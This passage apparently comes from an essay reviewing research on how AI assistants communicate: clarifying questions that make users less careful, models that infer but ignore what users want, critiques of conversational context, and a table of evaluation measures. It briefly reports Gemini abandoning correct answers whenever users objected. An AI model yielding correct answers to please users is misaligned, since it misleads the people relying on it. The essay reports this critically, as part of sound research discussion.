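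But clarifying questions can also make people less careful. In an experiment published in November 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to make three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two questions from an AI assistant about their preferences, and the other half went straight to its recommendation. Each participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a requirement shown on the screen.

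One task, for example, was to choose a smart lock and have it working within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant would rather install the lock or have someone else do it. A recommendation could match that preference and still be faulty because the lock wouldn't be working in time.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted faulty recommendations unchanged. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Their general trust in AI hadn't changed, so asking people whether they trust a system wouldn't have revealed the problem.

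This doesn't mean that assistants should stop asking questions. Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of mistakes in both groups, but in real use, good questions should reduce the number of mistakes. The group that answered questions also received recommendations fitted to their answers, so we can't tell from the study whether the questions or the better fit made people less careful. People miss a lot of mistakes anyway. In a pilot with 21 participants, only six noticed a broken requirement and one noticed a factual error.

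The experiment shows why a feeling of being understood is a poor measure of communication. An assistant can understand what somebody prefers and still give them bad advice. A user's "yes" to "Is that clear?" is also weak evidence of understanding, because people also say yes when they have misunderstood. Asking what they will do next is more informative. If a traveller answers "I'm going to platform five" and that is the wrong platform, the assistant can correct the mistake.

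### Knowing what somebody wants

Communication can also fail when a model has the information it needs but doesn't use it. Kwon looked for such cases in *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026). In each test message, someone presents something they made, such as a birdhouse. Each message has two versions, which differ only in an earlier sentence that shows whether the person is proud of the work and wants recognition, or wants blunt criticism.

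Kwon trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models just before they replied. It always identified the response the person wanted, even in messages with new wording. A classifier that used only the words in the message did no better than chance. When the message only implied what the person wanted, for instance by mentioning that a birdhouse was a birthday present, the first classifier was still 87 to 95 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent from the words alone.

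The models didn't always use this information. Two Qwen models and a Llama model offered unwanted feedback to between 35 and 43 per cent of the people who wanted recognition. The other three did so for 7 to 18 per cent. When Kwon strengthened a related pattern of activity inside the first three, they gave the wanted kind of reply in 85 to 98 per cent of cases. But this also made the Qwen models withhold criticism from most of the people who had asked for it.

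A clear instruction worked nearly as well on the smallest Qwen model, raising its success rate from 65 to 93 per cent. Telling the model to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45 per cent, apparently because this prompted it to offer help.

The evidence is limited. Kwon worked alone and used 60 objects in fixed sentence patterns, plus 23 messages written by hand that sounded more natural. The six models had at most 14 billion parameters. Kwon acknowledges that someone who is proud of a birdhouse might also welcome a tip. The messages also said "here it is" without including anything. One reply that Kwon counts as a failure offers to read a short story and comment on it if the user shares it, which seems a fair response to someone who forgot to attach it.

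Still, the study is a reason not to judge a model only by what researchers can find inside it. If a waiter realises that a customer is in a hurry but recites all the specials anyway, the customer would reasonably judge the waiter by the recital.

### Context that people share

Some philosophers think these failures come from the way developers build language models. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, list eleven things that a good conversational partner should do, such as keeping track of what both sides take for granted, following changes of topic, recognising what people imply and pointing out misunderstandings. They suggest that the design of current models may fundamentally limit how well they can do these things, for three reasons:

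- **Memory.** A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If it loses earlier messages, it may contradict itself or forget what "he" refers to. If it keeps everything, it may mix up separate matters, for example by bringing a user's interest in philosophy into a question about a holiday.
- **Prompts.** Friends build up a shared background as they talk, while a chatbot's user has to describe the situation, purpose and audience in advance. The model then tends to interpret everything that follows within this first description.
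- **Character.** People speak differently to a friend and to a dean. Developers train a model to have one set of values and one manner, which it then uses with everybody.

The memory problem is real, but it now looks less like a fundamental limit. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can save facts about a user and search earlier conversations, and some keep a separate memory for each project. Deleting a model's own replies improved its maths, which supports the worry about keeping too much but also suggests that a system could keep some things and drop others. People also remember selectively, and they sometimes bring up unrelated subjects, such as philosophy in a conversation about holidays.

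The experiments with divided instructions support the complaint about prompts, since the models kept their first interpretation. But if *Found in Conversation* is right, further training can correct much of this. Voice systems let people interrupt, and some respond to the sound of a voice as well as its words, so users no longer have to describe everything in writing. Sterken and Kirkpatrick recommend that models ask more often what users mean. The smart-lock experiment suggests combining this with encouragement to check the answer.

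They overstate how fixed a model's character is when they write that nobody can persuade it to be sarcastic without "jailbreaking" it, which means tricking it into ignoring its rules. Today's chatbots will be sarcastic if a user asks, and they readily explain physics to a five-year-old. The chatbots' underlying values are harder to change through conversation, but that isn't always a fault. In Piwek's trials, Gemini gave up correct answers whenever a user objected, and it would have been a better partner if it had yielded less easily.

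A language model's context window holds text, whereas the context of a conversation includes where and when people are speaking and what they assume they both know. Developers keep enlarging the context window, but Gvoždiak thinks this doesn't bring it closer to the context of a conversation, and that users have to do more and more work to supply what is missing. Gvoždiak calls this "context frustration".

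The medical trial illustrates the distinction. In about two thirds of the conversations, a relevant condition appeared on the participant's screen and in the model's context window, but many participants didn't take it as an explanation of their symptoms. A larger context window wouldn't have helped them, because the condition was already in the existing one.

Memory can have the same weakness. Suppose a chatbot has saved a user's nut allergy, and the user has forgotten mentioning it. If the chatbot leaves nuts out of a recipe without saying so, the user may add some. The allergy is in the chatbot's context, but the user and the chatbot don't share an understanding that the recipe has to be free of nuts. Saying "I've left out the nuts because of your allergy" would fix this.

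Tools can supply other parts of the context. A phone can give a model the time and the user's location, and a camera can show it the mushroom, though not whether the person plans to eat it or draw it. Gvoždiak concludes that people and language models can't, even in principle, reach a shared context the way two people can, because the assumptions available to each are too different.

Grounding between people requires only enough understanding for the purpose at hand, and a language model and its user seem able to reach that too. If a chatbot reads back a restaurant booking for four people at eight on Saturday and the user corrects it to five people, they share enough understanding to book the table. They may have nothing else in common, but the same is true of many callers and the restaurant staff who take their bookings.

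### Choosing a measure

The right test depends on what one wants to know.

| Question | What to measure | What not to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model human-like? | For single replies, whether judges can tell them from a person's. For many replies, whether they vary as people's do. | Perplexity on text that people wrote |
| Is the reply accurate? | Whether its claims match the facts, according to someone who can check them. | Overlap with a reference, or votes from people who don't know the answer |
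| Is the reply appropriate? | The judgement of people who know the situation and purpose, especially the person who asked. | How often people say it |
| Did the other person understand? | What that person can explain or do afterwards, compared with similar people who got help elsewhere. | Exam scores, simulated users, or the person's feeling of having understood |
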